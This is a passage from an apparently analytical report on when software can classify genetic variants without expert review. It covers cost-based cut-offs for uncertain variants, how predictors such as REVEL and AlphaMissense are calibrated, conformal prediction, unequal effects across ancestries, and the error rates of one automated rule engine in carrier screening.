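If doctors follow the guideline and base no decision on a VUS, the patient receives the same care as someone with a benign variant, so the choice at the cut-off is between acting and not acting. Without review, the best cut-off is F/(F + M), where F is the cost of a false pathogenic call and M is the cost of a false benign one. This equals 0.90 only if F is nine times M. IARC's cut-off of 0.95 implies a ratio of 19, so the workgroup more than halved the implied ratio when it lowered the cut-off to 0.90.

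A ratio of nine is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimates for *BRCA* testing, which compared about 640 needless removals of the ovaries with up to 260 extra ovarian cancers. For 640 needless operations to be nine times as bad as 260 cancers, each operation would have to be as bad as 3.7 ovarian cancers, which hardly anyone would accept.

The cut-off is easier to defend than this suggests. A woman with a VUS and a strong family history can still have extra screening, so missing her variant does less harm than the estimate assumes. A laboratory can also upgrade a VUS later, whereas an operation is irreversible. Both points raise the ratio of F to M. Neither argument holds for a newborn with a treatable metabolic disease, who may suffer permanent damage within weeks.

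If a laboratory stops reviewing variants once their probability of being pathogenic reaches 0.90, it implies that a review costs a tenth as much as a false pathogenic call. This assumes that the reviewer is never wrong, in which case review is worthwhile only when the probability is below 1 − r/F, where r is the cost of a review and F is the cost of a false pathogenic call.

| Cut-off | Cost of a false pathogenic call relative to a missed variant, if doctors treat a VUS as benign | Cost of a review at which faultless review stops paying | The same in dollars, if F is $30,000 |
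|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 times | F/10 | $3,000 |
| 0.95 | 19 times | F/20 | $1,500 |
| 0.99 | 99 times | F/100 | $300 |

Half an hour of an analyst's time costs about $40. At that price, a faultless reviewer would be worth consulting up to a probability of 0.9987, and 0.90 would be the right limit only if a false pathogenic call cost $400. Reviewers make mistakes, and with an error rate of about 5%, the limit falls near 0.90. That is a coincidence of the invented costs, and a laboratory with better reviewers or a riskier gene would get a different limit.

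In a third reading of the five classes, a VUS has the same cost, in worry and extra appointments, whatever the variant turns out to be. Cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.10 then imply that this cost is a tenth of F and a tenth of M, so the two errors are equally bad. The same cut-offs can therefore imply that a false pathogenic call is nine times as bad as a missed variant or equally bad, depending on what doctors do with a VUS. Anyone deriving the cut-offs from costs would first have had to settle what doctors do with a VUS.

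Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues come closest to discussing how serious different errors are. They worried more about the rule that overstates a variant's probability of being pathogenic than about the one that understates it, because they thought overstatement was more likely to cause a serious clinical error. They put no figures on either error. They were also comparing "pathogenic" with "likely pathogenic", and that boundary matters less to patients than the one at 0.90. In its 2026 statement on uncertain variants, ACMG gives the lowest priority to updating a report when a variant moves between those two classes, and the highest when it moves from either of them to VUS, likely benign or benign.

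### When to report an uncertain variant

The 2026 statement, by Mighton and colleagues, uses priors more explicitly than the 2015 guideline did. They say that the prior probability strongly guided their advice to report a VUS that fits a patient's symptoms, but generally not one found in a person without symptoms. With a prior of 0.10, a VUS with three points has about a 50% probability of being the cause of the patient's illness, and samples from relatives might settle whether it is. With a prior of 0.01, the same three points give a probability of 8%, so following up a dozen such variants would on average find one that matters.

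Another reason for the advice is the number of uncertain results, which now appear in about 33% of multigene panel reports. Panels have grown to include genes with little connection to the patient's symptoms, which lowers the prior probability that each variant they find is pathogenic.

Some of the exceptions depend on costs. In carrier screening, a laboratory can report a VUS if the person's partner has a pathogenic variant in the same gene. Mighton and colleagues acknowledge that the partner's result doesn't make the VUS more likely to be pathogenic, but if it is pathogenic, the couple could have an affected child, so M is much higher. In newborn screening, a laboratory may report a strongly suspected VUS on one copy of a gene when the other copy has a pathogenic variant, provided that a clinical or biochemical test can confirm the disease. The follow-up is cheap relative to the harm it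 could prevent.

Mighton and colleagues' survey drew 828 responses from 43 countries, and most respondents agreed with nearly all the recommendations. The 36 patients and representatives of patient organisations generally wanted laboratories to report uncertain variants in more situations than clinicians or laboratory staff did. They were already active in advocacy groups and may not be typical, but their answers suggest that some patients consider an uncertain result less of a burden than professionals assume.

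### The draft standard and its three bands

Much of the statement is about the upcoming version 4.0 of the classification standard (SVC v4.0), which ClinGen still labels a draft. The new version will use points to divide the VUS class into VUS-low, VUS-mid and VUS-high. Mighton and colleagues advise that it may be best for laboratories that don't yet use such bands to wait for the official point ranges.

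The current VUS class runs from zero to five points. If it were split into three bands of two scores each, then at a prior of 0.10 VUS-low would cover probabilities of 0.10 to 0.19, VUS-mid 0.32 to 0.50 and VUS-high 0.68 to 0.81. With the invented cost of $60,000 for a missed variant, the expected cost of treating a variant as benign would be $6,000 at the bottom of the class and nearly $49,000 at the top. If an engine returns "VUS" for both, whoever decides what to review next can't see that difference.

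The draft also limits how much any one kind of evidence can count. In ClinGen's data model, software adds up the points within a group, cuts the total to a maximum and rounds fractions down. In one example, observations of affected people worth 2.5 and 3 points total 5.5, which the cap reduces to 5. Caps offer some protection when several pieces of evidence come from the same source and are not independent. They also weaken the link between points and odds, because evidence above the cap adds nothing. A laboratory therefore shouldn't assume that the table of probabilities above will apply to version 4.0.

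### Do scores predict later reclassification?

Four American laboratories have used bands of this kind for 10 to 15 years, each with its own definitions. Their pooled records cover 151,368 variants. No variant in the lowest band was later reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic for a single-gene disease. In the highest band, 10.2% of variants changed class or band, more than in any other category. Variants in the highest band were 1.4 times as likely to move down as up, compared with 6 times in the middle band and 9 times in the lowest.

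One of the laboratories already leaves most variants in the lowest band off its hereditary cancer reports, and Mighton and colleagues suggest that others consider this where the prior is low. The record supports the suggestion, but 96.7% of the variants kept their class over the study period mostly because no one reviewed them again, so a pathogenic variant in the lowest band that no analyst reopened would count as a success for the policy.

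These figures are hard to interpret, as the highest band shows. Of the 519 variants in that band that changed, roughly 215 moved up, necessarily to likely pathogenic or pathogenic, and only two moved down as far as likely benign. Nearly all the variants that left the VUS class therefore ended up on the pathogenic side. But a variant near the top of the VUS range may need only one more point to become likely pathogenic, while it would have to lose about six to become likely benign.

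The largest series comes from a laboratory that has used its own points system, Sherloc, since before the draft standard existed. *The ten year evolution of Sherloc*, a preprint, covers 2.6 million variants from 5.5 million patients tested between 2016 and 2025. The ratio of upgrades to downgrades rose with a variant's score. The score explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of that ratio, but only 49% of the variation in how often variants changed class at all.

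The first result is weaker support for reading points as probabilities than it looks, because part of it would appear even if the points meant nothing. Suppose a VUS gains or loses one point at random, with equal chances, until it reaches either 6 (likely pathogenic) or −1 (likely benign). A variant that starts at five points will reach the upper limit first in six cases out of seven, and one that starts at zero will do so in one case out of seven. Across the six possible starting scores, the logarithm of the ratio of upgrades to downgrades is almost perfectly linear (r² above 0.99).

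A strong correlation between the score and the direction of reclassification doesn't establish that a variant with a score of five is pathogenic 81% of the time. Testing that would require evidence that wasn't used to calculate the score, such as which carriers became ill. The laboratory also uses the same system to assign both the score and the later class, so an error in that system could affect both.

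The weaker correlation is more useful for deciding what to review. Review is worthwhile only if it can settle enough variants, and the score is a mediocre guide to which ones it will settle. Most reclassified variants in the Sherloc series had intermediate scores. The laboratory had classified 32,241 variants under the earliest version of the system in the study. By the end of the study, 3,834 VUS among them had changed class, and 73% of those changes relied on kinds of evidence that the laboratory added to its rules later. An expert reviewing those variants at the start, under the rules of the time, could not have resolved most of them the same way. It might be better to send such variants back for review when a new kind of evidence becomes available than to review them all once at the start.

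The laboratory's reversals, presumably switches between the pathogenic and benign sides, fell from 13 of 2,909 (0.45%) under the early version to 7 of 61,587 (0.011%) under the latest. Some of that fortyfold drop may be real improvement, but recent classifications have also had far less time to be overturned. Software contributes a good deal to these classifications, since 21% of 615,341 recent ones changed when the laboratory simulated removing the AI-dependent criteria.

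### Who has to look at a variant

A reporting threshold determines which class a variant receives. Laboratories have separate rules for whether a person has to examine the variant first, and most of those rules don't depend on the probability.

BA1 is the criterion that most clearly permits skipping review, since it classifies a variant as benign based on its frequency alone. The usual cut-off is 5% of the copies of the gene in a population, at which about one person in ten carries the variant. Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues left BA1 out of their calculation because it treats one fact as conclusive regardless of other evidence, although they thought it useful as a filter.

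A few disease-causing variants have a population frequency above 5%. When researchers searched for variants above that frequency in any continental population, they found 103 that had been reported as pathogenic. After they removed errors and applied further criteria, nine remained to classify by hand. This is an efficient use of experts because one review of a common variant serves everyone who carries it, while rare variants need nearly one review per family.

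British laboratories are not allowed to call a variant pathogenic or likely pathogenic on a single criterion, however strong. One piece of very strong evidence scores eight points, which corresponds to a 0.975 probability of pathogenicity at the usual prior, but Durkie and colleagues class the variant as a VUS until a second piece supports it. The rule guards against a mistake in that single criterion, a risk the points total cannot reflect. A laboratory could apply the same idea to deferral by sending an expert any variant whose class would change if one automated criterion were removed.

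Human sign-out applies to every report, whatever the variant's probability of being pathogenic. Richards and colleagues call for a board-certified specialist or equivalent, with no exception even at a probability of 0.999. They also strongly recommend testing in a laboratory approved under CLIA, the American federal rules for clinical laboratories. Austin-Tse and colleagues recommend a second reader, also regardless of the probability. Under these recommendations, software can prepare a pathogenic call but cannot release it, so automation can save only the time an expert spends before signing.

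The protection a signature gives depends on what the signer examines. A director who reads a one-page summary of a software-compiled file has met the sign-out requirement but is unlikely to notice that two published patients were the same person. Under the cost rule, such a signature would count as a low-cost review with a high error rate. The signer also never sees the variants that a filter removed. Durkie and colleagues accept that many variants in a pipeline's output need no formal classification, and make a clinical scientist responsible for identifying the ones that do.

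The professional rules therefore require a person to review every pathogenic call but let software dismiss millions of variants that no one looks at. This is unavoidable because there are far more variants to dismiss than pathogenic calls to review, but a laboratory that wants to skip more reviews can't use either practice to set its thresholds. It also has to tell its users what it has changed. Mighton and colleagues note that the College of American Pathologists, for example, requires laboratories to notify doctors of significant changes to what a test reports, which would include a decision to stop reporting the lowest band of VUS. ACMG's recommendations are voluntary, and national laws on laboratories and medical software may impose further duties.

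## Can a model's confidence decide which variants need review?

Under the cost rule, a variant goes to an expert when its probability of being pathogenic falls within the review range. Variant effect predictors instead give a score that ranks variants from least to most damaging, and a variant that scores 0.90 may have much less than a 90% chance of causing disease. Before a laboratory can use scores to decide which variants to defer, someone has to establish what probability each score corresponds to.

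### How a score becomes a probability

In 2022, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues published a method for this in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* and applied it to 13 predictors. They started with 11,834 rare missense variants that laboratories had classified in ClinVar by December 2019, leaving out any they could identify in the predictors' training data.

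About 48% of these variants were pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The share is far lower among the rare variants that people carry, so the team estimated it separately, using known pathogenic variants from ClinVar and rare variants in disease genes from gnomAD, the population database. An algorithm repeatedly picked a pathogenic variant and removed the gnomAD variant that most resembled it. Close matches began to run out after it had removed 4.41% of the gnomAD variants, and the team used that percentage as the prior probability.

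The method then takes a window around each score, wide enough to hold at least 100 classified variants, and counts how many are pathogenic. Pathogenic variants are heavily overrepresented in ClinVar, so the method corrects for this by counting each harmless variant 20.2 times. If 80 of 100 variants in the window are pathogenic, the probability that a variant with that score is pathogenic is 80/(80 + 20 × 20.2), or about 17%. Even with 97 pathogenic variants and three harmless ones, the probability is only about 62%.

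The last step converts these probabilities into the evidence grades of the ACMG/AMP guideline. With a prior of 4.41% instead of the usual 10%, each grade requires a larger increase in the odds of pathogenicity. Strong evidence must multiply the odds by 33.5, compared with 18.7 in the original calculation. Pejaver and colleagues also repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data and set the cut-offs cautiously enough to allow for the variation.

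In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (2025), Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues applied the method to three newer predictors. AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind, uses protein sequences and structures. ESM1b is a language model trained on protein sequences, and VARITY was trained partly on classified variants. The table shows their score intervals next to those of REVEL, which combines the scores of older tools. The probabilities assume the 4.41% prior and no evidence other than the score. For ESM1b, lower scores indicate more damage.

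| Points | Probability of pathogenicity | REVEL | AlphaMissense | ESM1b | VARITY_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 (strong) | 0.61 or more | 0.932 and above | 0.990 and above | −24.0 and below | 0.965 and above |
| +3 | 0.39 or more | 0.879–0.931 | 0.972–0.989 | −23.9 to −14.0 | 0.915–0.964 |
| +2 (moderate) | 0.21 or more | 0.773–0.878 | 0.906–0.971 | −13.9 to −12.2 | 0.842–0.914 |
| +1 (supporting) | 0.10 or more | 0.644–0.772 | 0.792–0.905 | −12.1 to −10.7 | 0.675–0.841 |
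| 0 (no evidence) | about 0.02–0.10 | 0.291–0.643 | 0.170–0.791 | −10.6 to −6.4 | 0.252–0.674 |
| −1 (supporting) | 0.019 or less | 0.184–0.290 | 0.100–0.169 | −6.3 to −3.2 | 0.117–0.251 |
| −2 (moderate) | 0.008 or less | 0.053–0.183 | 0.071–0.099 | −3.1 to 8.7 | 0.064–0.116 |
| −3 | 0.003 or less | 0.017–0.052 | 0.070 and below | 8.8 and above | 0.037–0.063 |
| −4 (strong) | 0.001 or less | 0.016 and below | none | none | 0.036 and below |

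A score in the zero row provides no useful evidence either way. Most of the 13 tools in the first study left 26–50% of rare gnomAD variants without useful evidence, counting variants they could not score, and three tools left about 75% or more.

With the invented costs used earlier and a reviewer who makes some mistakes, variants needed review when their probability of being pathogenic was between 0.0125 and 0.975. Strong pathogenic evidence starts at 0.61. When Pejaver and colleagues checked their cut-offs on 9,114 variants added to ClinVar over the following year, the strong intervals of four tools multiplied the odds by 39 to 57, which implies average probabilities of 0.65 to 0.73. On these figures, a high score alone could not excuse a variant from review as pathogenic. A low score could excuse some variants as benign, because two benign points mean a probability of 0.008 or less.

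### AlphaMissense's "ambiguous" class

AlphaMissense labels a variant "likely benign" below a score of 0.34, "likely pathogenic" above 0.564 and "ambiguous" in between. The "ambiguous" label is a form of abstention, and it applies to about 11% of all possible missense variants. The developers chose the two cut-offs so that about 90% of the calls on either side would agree with ClinVar.

Bergquist and colleagues found that a score of 0.564, the cut-off for "likely pathogenic", doesn't amount to even supporting evidence of pathogenicity, so the cut-off isn't a ready-made deferral rule. The prior probability of pathogenicity explains much of the gap between the label and the strength of the evidence. Suppose that half the variants in a test set are pathogenic and 90% of the "likely pathogenic" calls are right. Those calls multiply the odds of pathogenicity by nine. Among rare variants from the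 general population, where the prior is 4.41%, the same calls would be right only 29% of the time, and those just above the cut-off would be right less often.

AlphaMissense labels a variant that scores 0.60 "likely pathogenic", but the calibrated scale gives it no points. The range of scores that earns no points on that scale is nearly three times as wide as AlphaMissense's ambiguous class. Bergquist and colleagues also object to the label, because clinical laboratories reserve "likely pathogenic" for variants with several lines of evidence.

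Developers of older tools made similar choices. CADD, a widely used predictor, has a recommended cut-off of 20 for damaging variants. Pejaver and colleagues found that a score of 20 is moderate evidence that a variant is *benign*, and that the cut-off flags 65% of rare gnomAD variants as damaging.

Comparisons with clinical classifications can hide how many variants a model leaves undecided. *Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants*, a study of inherited retinal disease, counts a variant as concordant when the two sources agree and discordant when they give opposite classifications, so an ambiguous result is neither. A model could therefore reduce its discordant results by classifying more of the hard variants as ambiguous. *Discordance between a deep learning model and clinical-grade variant pathogenicity classification* (Kong, Lee and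 colleagues, 2025) examines the same kind of conflict in a group of patients with rare diseases.

### What the scores do to one patient's list

After the 2022 calibration, some users worried that too many variants were reaching strong evidence. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* (Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues, 2024) checked this in the genomes of 300 people with suspected rare diseases. Each person had a median of 75.5 rare missense variants in genes linked to disease. With each of four tools, a median of one of these variants per person reached strong evidence of pathogenicity.

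Most of those strong variants don't explain the patient's illness. Variants with moderate or strong evidence were about four times as common in recessive genes as in dominant ones, and one altered copy of a recessive gene usually does no harm. ClinVar had entries for 54–72% of the strong variants, depending on the tool. Laboratories had classified 7–10% of these as benign or likely benign, and most of the rest were uncertain or disputed.

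REVEL's averages also show how much work deferral by score would save. Of about 79 variants per person, about 31 had at least moderate benign evidence, which puts them below the review range. The other 48 included 18 with no evidence and 11 that REVEL couldn't score. Reviewing those 48 would take an analyst 24 hours at half an hour each. In practice, a laboratory would drop most of them before review because the gene doesn't fit the patient's symptoms or the patient has only one altered copy of a recessive gene. That step relies on information about the patient that the predictor doesn't use.

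Calibration matters more once a score is combined with other evidence. Before her parents gave samples, the four-year-old girl with seizures had five points, one of them from predictors, and her variant was a VUS. If the variant scored 0.95 on REVEL, the predictor would contribute four points instead of one, raising her total to eight. A rule engine would then call the variant likely pathogenic, and nobody would need to ask for the parents' samples.

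Two of her other points come from a pathogenic variant at the same position, which predictors may already reflect. To avoid this double counting, Pejaver and colleagues limit the combined weight of a predictor and one related criterion, location in a critical region of the protein, to four points. If a laboratory extended that limit to the evidence from the neighbouring variant, she would have six points, the minimum for likely pathogenic. If it also used Laner's lower weight for absence from the population database, she would have five and be back at VUS. The 0.975 that an engine reports for eight points does not show that the class depends on a judgement about overlap, so a laboratory could send an expert any variant for which it does.

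### One scale for thousands of genes

The calibration pools variants from 1,914 genes because few genes have enough classified variants. A probability can be right on average across those genes but wrong in nearly every one of them. The preprint *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate prior for each of 648 genes. The priors ranged from nearly zero to 32.2%, with a median of 5%.

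The next table shows the probability for the same evidence under different priors. Each value is calculated at the weakest score in its interval, assuming that a given score multiplies the odds by the same factor in every gene.

| Evidence from the score | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.044 | Prior 0.10 | Prior 0.322 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, benign | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.076 |
| Supporting, pathogenic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
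| Strong, pathogenic | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Under the invented costs, having software call a variant benign on moderate benign evidence is cheaper than review at the two lower priors. At the highest prior, the automated call has an expected cost of about $4,500, compared with $750 for review. The model's confidence would be the same in all four cases.

Scores also don't work equally well in every gene. *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024) tested REVEL and BayesDel, another leading predictor, in 3,668 disease genes, one score interval at a time. Only about 10% of the intervals contained enough classified variants to analyse. Of those, about 70% had more wrong predictions than the calibration pooled across genes implies. About 22% of the missense VUS in these genes had scores in such intervals. Malvika Tejura, a lead author,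 said in the Brotman Baty Institute's *New BBI Study Reveals Need for Gene-Specific Calibration* that pooling hides the genes in which the calibration performs badly.

Another critique, *Toward trustable use of machine learning models of variant effects* (2024), calls the pooled calibration an important step forward with important limitations. It asks for reliable evidence of how well each model performs, where it applies and how robust it is, and proposes principles for obtaining it. Where a model applies matters most for a deferral rule, because a laboratory needs to know which genes to exclude before it trusts a score.

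Critics and defenders of the pooled approach then worked together on a replacement. Pejaver, Bergquist and three people who worked on the study of 3,668 genes all contributed to the 2026 preprint. Its method fits 11 different curves to each gene's classified variants, uses simulations to estimate each curve's error, and keeps the best curve. A gene passes if the average error is no more than one evidence point. This is a fairly loose standard for deferral because one point roughly doubles or halves the odds. A variant reported at 0.90 might really be at 0.81 or 0.95.

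In *MSH2*, a gene linked to hereditary bowel cancer, the pooled calibration of REVEL gave evidence in the right direction to 53% of variants with known classes, and the gene's own calibration raised this to 93%. Across all the genes that qualified, gene-specific calibration raised the typical share of variants with any evidence from 68% to 80%. Score intervals also matched their evidence grades better, most clearly for REVEL, though for AlphaMissense the improvement could have been due to chance.

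Only 132 genes, about 3% of those linked to disease, qualified for at least one predictor. A laboratory could still use their calibrations often because these genes are heavily tested, with a median of 565 missense VUS each, compared with 28 in a typical disease gene.

For another 2,637 genes, Chen and colleagues pooled domains, the structural units of proteins, whose scores follow similar patterns. With REVEL, this raised the share of benign variants given benign evidence by 8.5 percentage points, but it also raised the share of pathogenic variants given benign evidence by 3.2 points. In a laboratory that considers a missed pathogenic variant twice as harmful as a false alarm, the added benign evidence for pathogenic variants could cancel much of the benefit. Combining the two approaches raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.78 for AlphaMissense and from 0.73 to 0.75 for REVEL, but lowered it from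 0.74 to 0.71 for a third predictor, MutPred2.

Gene-specific thresholds are an older idea that was limited by the same shortage of data. *GAVIN*, a program for medical sequencing, set separate cut-offs for each gene and reached a median accuracy of 87.5% where its underlying score was informative, compared with 84.5% for general cut-offs. Its accuracy was lowest in genes with few classified variants.

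### When the test repeats the training data

A predictor's confidence will look more reliable than it is if the predictor is tested on the variants it was trained on. Even with those variants removed, a model can score well without learning much about individual variants, by learning which genes have mostly pathogenic entries in ClinVar and which have mostly benign ones. This imbalance between genes exists partly because of which genes researchers have chosen to study.

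*Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* (Rastogi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 predictors on 10,456 variants that entered ClinVar or HGMD after October 2021. The study is part of CAGI, a long-running series of independent tests of genome interpretation. It excluded any variant that shared a position with one already in the databases. It measured the chance that a predictor scores a random pathogenic variant higher than a random benign one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect predictor.

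AlphaMissense and VARITY_R reached 0.88. A baseline that gave every variant in a gene the same score, based only on how many of the gene's earlier entries were pathogenic, reached 0.74. That baseline would be useless for choosing which of a gene's variants to review, because its confidence is the same for all of them.

Rastogi and colleagues then balanced the test, with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants from each gene. Many predictors trained on database labels did worse, while AlphaMissense and others not trained on such labels did about as well as before. The balanced test is probably too harsh, since some genes do tolerate fewer changes than others. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, found a similar effect across the whole genome, where large AI models had scored too high because pathogenic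 variants are more common in some types of region than in others.

In the CAGI test, predictors generally did better on variants that all the tools could score, so a missing score suggests a hard variant. Software should send such a variant to an expert instead of counting the missing score as zero evidence. Performance also differed between high and low scores. One tool, MISTIC, was good at avoiding false pathogenic calls but did poorly when it had to find nearly all the pathogenic variants. A laboratory that wants to skip review of probable benign variants should therefore choose a tool by its performance at low scores rather than by its overall ranking.

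The classifications used to test a model can also make the test circular. If a laboratory counts a high score as evidence for "pathogenic", high scores will predict pathogenic classifications in later tests. This problem will probably grow, because the laboratory behind Sherloc already relies on AI-dependent criteria for many of its classifications. Rastogi and colleagues want databases to record which evidence supported each classification.

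Chen and colleagues had such records for variants that ClinGen's expert panels had classified. In 16 genes, they looked only at variants whose class was clear without any predictor. REVEL's gene-specific evidence supported the correct class for 83% to 100% of these variants, depending on the gene, and it matched or beat the pooled calibration in 12 of the 16 genes. In a separate test, they replaced the panels' predictor evidence with their own for 787 variants. The number of VUS fell from 135 to 103, and no variant switched between the pathogenic and benign sides. The lack of switching is reassuring about stability, but nobody yet knows whether the 32 variants that left the VUS class were reclassified correctly.

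Chen and colleagues checked the models' scores against people's health, which doesn't depend on how anyone classified their variants. They used data from All of Us, an American research programme that links DNA to health records. For *BRCA2*, people with variants that AlphaMissense scored at three points or more had 1.56 times the odds of disease, and those with four-point variants had 2.47 times the odds. REVEL's scores showed no significant link with disease in that gene under either calibration. Results for several other genes were inconsistent, and there were often few carriers at each level.

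Laboratory experiments can supply independent labels too. Deep mutational scanning measures the effects of thousands of variants of one gene in a single experiment. Livesey and Marsh (2025) caution that the assay may measure a function unrelated to how the gene causes disease.

### Disagreement between models

Some laboratories prefer comparing several models to relying on one model's probability. If the models disagree about a variant, the software sends it to an expert. A developer can train the same model several times from different random starting points and measure how much the results vary, or use predictors built by different groups.

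*Machine Learning Triage of LDLR Variants of Uncertain Significance Using Predictor Concordance* tried this approach on *LDLR*, a gene in which harmful variants cause very high cholesterol. It used a model trained on 2,870 classified variants to sort 1,092 variants of uncertain significance. The system rated 44.4% as leaning pathogenic and 24.5% as leaning benign. It gave no direction for the other 31%, half because the predictors disagreed and half because the evidence was too weak. The predictors disagreed on about 22% of missense variants.

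Those figures show how often the system abstains, but not whether it abstains on the right variants, because nobody knows the true class of a VUS. The split also looks odd, because most reclassified VUS move towards benign. *LDLR* may be an exception, since Chen and colleagues put its prior probability of pathogenicity at nearly twice the usual 10%, but the system may also classify too many variants as harmful. Its score of 0.99 on variants with known classes came partly from telling broad types of variant apart, which is an easy part of the task.

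Disagreement between models comes with no guarantee. It works as a warning only when the models make different mistakes, and variant effect predictors share training data, inputs and weaknesses. *Enhancing missense variant classification in predicted intrinsically disordered regions* deals with parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. In a test on 421 variants, an average of 75.4% of 56 existing predictors, or about 42 of them, misclassified the 20 hardest variants. A laboratory that accepted any call backed by three quarters of the tools would have accepted some of these errors. AlphaMissense and other tools wrongly classified two likely pathogenic variants as harmless, one in *FGA* and one in *HIF1A*.

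The 20 variants were selected for their difficulty, so they don't show how often a consensus is wrong overall. More generally, Pejaver and colleagues found that when SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD, three popular older tools, were used at their developers' cut-offs, agreement between any two or among all three did not reach the supporting level of evidence. Agreement between tools is therefore a poor reason to skip review, though disagreement is still a good reason to defer a variant to an expert.

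### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that comes with a guarantee. The laboratory chooses an acceptable error rate, say 5%, and sets aside variants whose classes are known and which were not used to train the model. For each variant, it calculates a misfit score, which measures how badly the model's output fits the true class. The score could be one minus the probability the model gave to that class, for example. The laboratory then finds the value that 95% of these scores fall below, with a small correction for sample size.

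For each new variant, the software checks both classes and keeps any whose misfit is below that level. If only one class remains, the software assigns that class. If both or neither remain, it defers to an expert. This method guarantees that the true class will be among those kept for at least 95% of variants on average. The guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model will defer much more often.

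Software could meet that average guarantee while missing every pathogenic variant. With a 4.41% prior probability that a variant is pathogenic, calling every variant benign would be right 95.6% of the time. The usual remedy is to limit errors separately for each class, so that the method excludes the true class for at most 5% of pathogenic variants and at most 5% of benign ones.

Even then, a pathogenic call may be more likely wrong than right. If 44 of 1,000 variants are pathogenic, a 5% error rate for harmless variants means the software could call 48 of the other 956 pathogenic. If it also correctly called 42 of the 44 pathogenic variants, more than half of its 90 pathogenic calls would be wrong. To reduce that share to 2.5%, the upper limit of the review range in the example, the laboratory would have to set the error rate for harmless variants at about 0.1%, which would require nearly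 900 variants already known to be harmless. It could find that many by pooling genes, but hardly ever within a single gene.

The guarantee also requires new variants to resemble the ones set aside, as if both had been drawn at random from the same source. Variants in clinical databases don't meet this condition. Pathogenic variants made up 48% of the ClinVar variants that Pejaver and colleagues used for calibration and 31% of those they collected a year later. Separate limits for each class can handle a change in that share, but not a change in how hard the variants are to classify. Laboratories classify the variants with plenty of evidence first, so those still waiting for a decision are probably harder. Published tests of conformal prediction on clinical variants are hard to find, so a laboratory would have to run its own, preferably on variants that were VUS when the software scored them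 and that later evidence resolved.

### Who ends up in the review queue

Deferral by confidence won't affect all patients equally. If a population database includes few people of a patient's ancestry, a harmless variant that is common in that group can look rare, pass the frequency filter and reach the predictor. Each of the 300 patients whom Stenton and colleagues studied had between 53 and 186 rare missense variants in disease genes, and REVEL provided no evidence on between 8 and 36 of them. Ancestry probably explains part of that spread.

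Predictors that use frequency as an input can make this worse. Rastogi and colleagues tested four such tools, and three became markedly less accurate when the benign variants were very rare. The version of BayesDel that uses frequency was better overall than the version that doesn't, but worse on the rarest variants. A patient from a poorly sampled population has more harmless variants that look very rare, so the tool that is better overall could well make more false pathogenic calls for that patient. The heart patients identified by Manrai and colleagues, most of African ancestry, received wrong results for a related reason.

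Deferral replaces some of these errors with waiting and uncertainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of variants fall in the review range for patients from a well-studied population and 20% for patients from a neglected one. If the model had to classify these variants itself, it would get a fifth of them wrong, giving errors on 2% and 4% of all variants. If experts review them all instead, they might settle 60% in the first group but only 40% in the second, which has fewer published cases and less population data. That leaves 4% of all variants in the first group and 12% in the second as variants of uncertain significance (VUS). Deferral therefore turns a twofold gap in errors into a threefold gap in uncertain results, and patients in the second group also wait for twice as many reviews.

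A VUS usually does less harm than a false call, so the second group is probably still better off with deferral. Forcing the software to defer equally often for both groups would bring back the errors, even though it would look fairer. A laboratory should instead track errors, waiting times and unresolved variants separately for each group, since an overall average would mostly reflect the largest group.

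Better evidence would narrow the gap more than a better threshold would. Analysts can offer tests to parents more readily when a database has little information on a variant, and they can look for frequency data from the patient's own population. Even a small sample can help when a variant is fairly common in that population, as the two misclassified heart variants were.

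## How often are automated classifications wrong when nobody reviews them?

Most of the evidence on how often unreviewed classifications are wrong comes from laboratories that compare the software's classifications with their experts' decisions and count the differences. These counts should separate false pathogenic and false benign calls from cases where the software reports a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) but experts consider the variant pathogenic. In those cases, as with a false benign call, the patient goes without a diagnosis, but the laboratory can see that the variant is unresolved and refer it for review.

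### A year of carrier screening

*Assessment of an automated approach for variant interpretation in screening* (Gall, Smart and colleagues, 2022) tested QIAGEN Clinical Insight (QCI), a commercial rule engine, on variants that Natera, an American company, found in carrier screening between November 2019 and November 2020. Natera's panels cover up to 274 genes. The study compared the classes QCI proposed with ClinVar entries on which at least two submissions agreed. Pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants counted as positive. All others, including variants of uncertain significance, counted as negative because Natera doesn't report them to carriers.

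The software called 295 of 1,299 positive variants negative (22.7%; the abstract gives 22.6%) and 73 of 4,232 negative variants positive (1.7%). The 1.7% rate understates the risk of accepting a positive call, because the software made only 1,077 positive calls and 6.8% of them were wrong. At the invented cost of $30,000 per false pathogenic call, accepting a positive call without review costs about $2,000 on average, far more than reviewing it.

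The results look worse when each variant counts once for every person who had it. The software would have missed 8,789 of 13,872 positive results (63.4%). It would also have reported 1,244 false positives, which is 0.06% of the negative results but a fifth of the positive results it would have issued. Overall agreement was still 99.5% because almost all the results were negative, and calling every variant negative would have given 99.3%.

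Each missed variant occurred in an average of 30 people, compared with five for each positive variant the software recognised. One reason is that the software counts a high frequency as evidence that a variant is benign, even if the variant is common in only one population, such as Ashkenazi Jews. Reviewing all 4,454 variants the software called negative, once each at $150, would have cost about $670,000, or $76 per missed carrier. A laboratory that reuses its classifications should therefore divide the price of a review by the number of patients who share the variant.

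None of these errors reached patients through the software alone, because Natera's scientists review its output. Qiagen doesn't market the program for unreviewed use, and its manual strongly advises users to check the evidence. When criteria conflict, the program defaults to a negative result, so many of the 295 misses were probably classified as VUS. Gall and colleagues don't separate these from false benign calls, but both have the same effect on a carrier.

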